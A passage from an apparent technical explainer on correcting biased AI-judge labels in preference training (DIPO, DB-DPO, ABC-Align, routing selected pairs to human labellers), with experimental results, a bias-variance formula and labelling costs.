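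This probability exists even if people's preferences are cyclic, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Unlike the Nash policy described earlier, the DIPO policy only has to beat one fixed opponent.

At each step, the current policy and the reference policy generate new responses, and the judge estimates how often the current policy wins. The method then subtracts the judge's bias, which it measures on the human-labelled pairs. It weights those pairs to resemble comparisons between the current policy and the reference, so the weights change as the policy changes. If the true weights are known, the correction is unbiased even with a bad judge.

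However, a policy moves away from the old responses as it learns. A human-labelled response that the current policy would almost never write gets a weight near zero, while one that it is now likely to write may get a very large weight. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, although their theory sets no limits. This keeps a few pairs from dominating, but the correction no longer fully accounts for changes in the policy.

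### Experiments with stand-ins for people

The experiments used no human labels. A reward model stood in for people on film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on summaries and dialogue. Xia and colleagues deliberately biased each judge towards the first response for reviews, towards longer text for summaries, and towards text to which the judge itself assigned high probability for dialogue. With these biases, the judges agreed with the stand-ins 63 to 67 percent of the time.

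In the main comparison, the stand-in labelled 20 percent of the pairs and the biased judge labelled the rest. Ordinary DPO pooled the two sets of labels. The last column shows DPO with the stand-in's labels on every pair. Win rates for reviews are against the starting model, and the other win rates are against responses from the original datasets.

| Task and evaluator | Pooled labels | DB-DPO | Stand-in's labels only |
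|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed between 29 and 55 percent of the gap. The dialogue figures have margins of error of 1.8 or 1.9 points, so the gains there are uncertain. None of the margins include variation between training runs. The results from GPT-6 Luna are useful because it labelled none of the training data.

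DIPO improved results less consistently. On summaries, it raised Haiku's win rate from 65.6 percent without the correction to 69.8 percent, but GPT-6 Luna's fell slightly, from 67.7 to 67.0 percent. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a term based only on the stand-in's labels, reached 75.8 and 72.2 percent. However, the added term also halves the effective KL penalty, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, so some of that gain may come from stronger optimisation.

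These experiments show that the method can move a policy towards a chosen source of labels when the judge has a known, strong bias. Haiku probably gives more consistent answers than a group of people would, and noisier labels would make the correction less precise.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

With very few human labels, an unbiased correction can be so noisy that it does more harm than the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only as much of it as the data justify. Applied to the win rates in the worked example, their estimate would be

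$$54a + 62b + 61(1-a-b)$$

Setting $a = b = 1$ gives the corrected estimate of 55 percent, and setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives the judge's own estimate of 62 percent. The bias is fully removed when $a = 1$ and fully retained when $a = 0$, while $b$ affects only the variance.

When the judge has labelled a very large number of pairs, the best choice is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias and $S$ is the part of the variance in human labels that the judge's labels cannot predict. The unbiased methods can never get their variance below $S/n$, which corresponds to the ceiling in Dorner and colleagues' analysis.

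Suppose the judge's bias is 7 points and it disagrees with people on 25 percent of pairs. With 500 human labels, $a^*$ is 0.93, so developers should apply nearly the whole correction. With only 20, $a^*$ is 0.34, so they should apply about a third of it. The typical error with 20 labels is then 5.7 points, compared with 9.7 for the best unbiased estimate and 7 for the judge alone.

However, developers do not know the bias. If they estimated it from twenty labels, the standard error would be about 11 points, so they could easily find no bias or one of 18 points. Frankel and colleagues apply the formula to the gradients used to adjust the model at each step, and tune $a$ and $b$ as training proceeds. This pools evidence from many steps, but the evidence about what people want still comes from the same small set of labels.

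The reward models had trusted labels for 1 to 10 percent of their training pairs. In the hardest setting, with 1 percent trusted labels and a fifth of the remaining labels flipped at random, ABC-Align predicted preferences with 77 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for an unbiased correction and 64 percent for training on the trusted labels alone. For DPO with 5 percent trusted labels, the figures were 72, 69 and 64 percent, respectively.

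Random flips are the easier kind of error to correct, because they rarely reverse a majority. The DPO experiment also used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so even the trusted labels came from a model.

Frankel and colleagues also tried small reward models as labellers, whose errors depended on the style of the responses. ABC-Align again performed best, by 3 to 7 points. But it also beat training on the trusted labels alone by 5 points when the other labels came from a model with a randomly initialised output layer, which agreed with people half the time. Those labels contain no information about preferences, so the gain must have another cause, perhaps regularisation or chance. That cause may also account for part of the gains with better labellers.

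### The human labels have to be valid

Every method above treats the human labels as correct. If the 500 people's choices in the worked example came partly from a habit of picking longer answers, the correction would move the estimate towards that habit. If the judge had noticed errors in proofs that the labellers missed, the correction would remove the judge's advantage as if it were bias. Dorner and colleagues make the related point that crowdworkers are themselves a biased judge that needs correcting when experts define the right answer.

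The doubts about human labels described earlier matter more here, since a few hundred human labels guide the correction of many thousands of model labels. It makes sense to spend more on each human label by having several careful labellers judge each pair. The sample also has to be random. If the developers collected human labels only on easy prompts, they would find little disagreement and leave the judge's errors on hard prompts uncorrected.

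### Sending selected pairs to people

Another approach is to have people label only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong and keep the model's labels for the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues learn which pairs to send to people and which to a model. According to Lambert, the best mixture in such work has people label the hard pairs and a model label most of the others.

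Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give a concrete rule for choosing pairs. A small model predicts the probability $\hat p$ that a particular person will prefer response A, and three larger models make their own predictions, with an average of $\mu$. The expected squared error of the small model's label, if the larger models are right, is

$$\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat p^2$$

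If the small model and the larger ones all predict 90 percent, the expected error is 0.09. If the larger models predict 40 percent instead, the expected error rises to 0.49, and the pair becomes a strong candidate for a human label. When the small model predicts 50 percent, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. The rule therefore ranks pairs on which the larger models contradict a confident prediction above pairs on which the small model is uncertain.

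Ding and colleagues also consider whose preferences the labels represent. In one setting, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose labels score 0.7 on the researchers' accuracy measure as for someone whose labels score 0.9. Improvements count double for people in a group that the developers prioritise.

With this setting, using true labels for 20 percent of the pairs closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between a policy trained entirely on the model's labels and one trained entirely on true labels. The people were synthetic profiles whose preferences came from a dataset, so the result shows how well the rule finds a model's errors in a simulation.

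Routing can use each human label more efficiently than random sampling, but it can miss errors that all the models share. If all four models overrate long answers, they will agree on the pairs that this bias makes them mislabel, and the rule will rarely send those pairs to a person. A random sample would include such pairs about as often as they occur in the data.

Developers also cannot use routed labels directly in the corrections above. A judge that is wrong on 25 percent of all pairs might be wrong on 50 percent of the pairs chosen because it seemed likely to fail on them, so subtracting the bias measured on those pairs could overcorrect. To fix this, developers can give every pair a known chance of selection and weight each human label by the inverse of that chance. A simpler option is to use some of the human labels on a random sample to measure the judge's bias and route the rest to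 the hard pairs.

### Costs and current practice

In 2026, Lambert put the price of a human label at $1 to $10 or more and the price of a model's label at less than a cent. At those prices, the judge's labels in the worked example cost at most about $105, while the 500 human labels cost $500 to $5,000.

The judge saves more when it agrees more closely with people. At 25 percent disagreement and with the best weights, the 500 human labels are as useful as about 650 without the judge, which saves 150 labels, or $150 to $1,500. At 10 percent disagreement, they are as useful as about 1,300, which saves $800 to $8,000. Labels from models keep getting cheaper and human labour does not, but a more accurate judge can raise these savings much more than a cheaper one can.

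Buying human preference data also involves difficulties beyond the price per label. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, delivered in batches, with much of the first batches thrown out while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want. Vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets. Buyers also need a working training process before they can use the data.

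Lambert notes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that academic studies find model labels perform comparably to human labels, but leading laboratories still pay for human labels to gain an advantage over rivals. He writes that models have largely replaced people for writing example answers, because they now write better ones than most people can at scale. People remain essential for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing which answers are right.

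Lambert also suggests that some of the advantage may come from what accompanies human labels, such as real users' prompts and the feedback implicit in how they use a product. If so, a laboratory could benefit greatly from human data even if the human labels were no more valid than a model's. Outsiders cannot check this because the laboratories do not publish the data, and Lambert knows of no study of how the best balance of human and model labels varies by type of task.

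Contracts often forbid buyers of human preference data to release it, and very few open models come with such data and a full account of how it was collected. Lambert's best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. This scarcity is probably one reason researchers have tested methods for correcting model labels mostly on simulated people.
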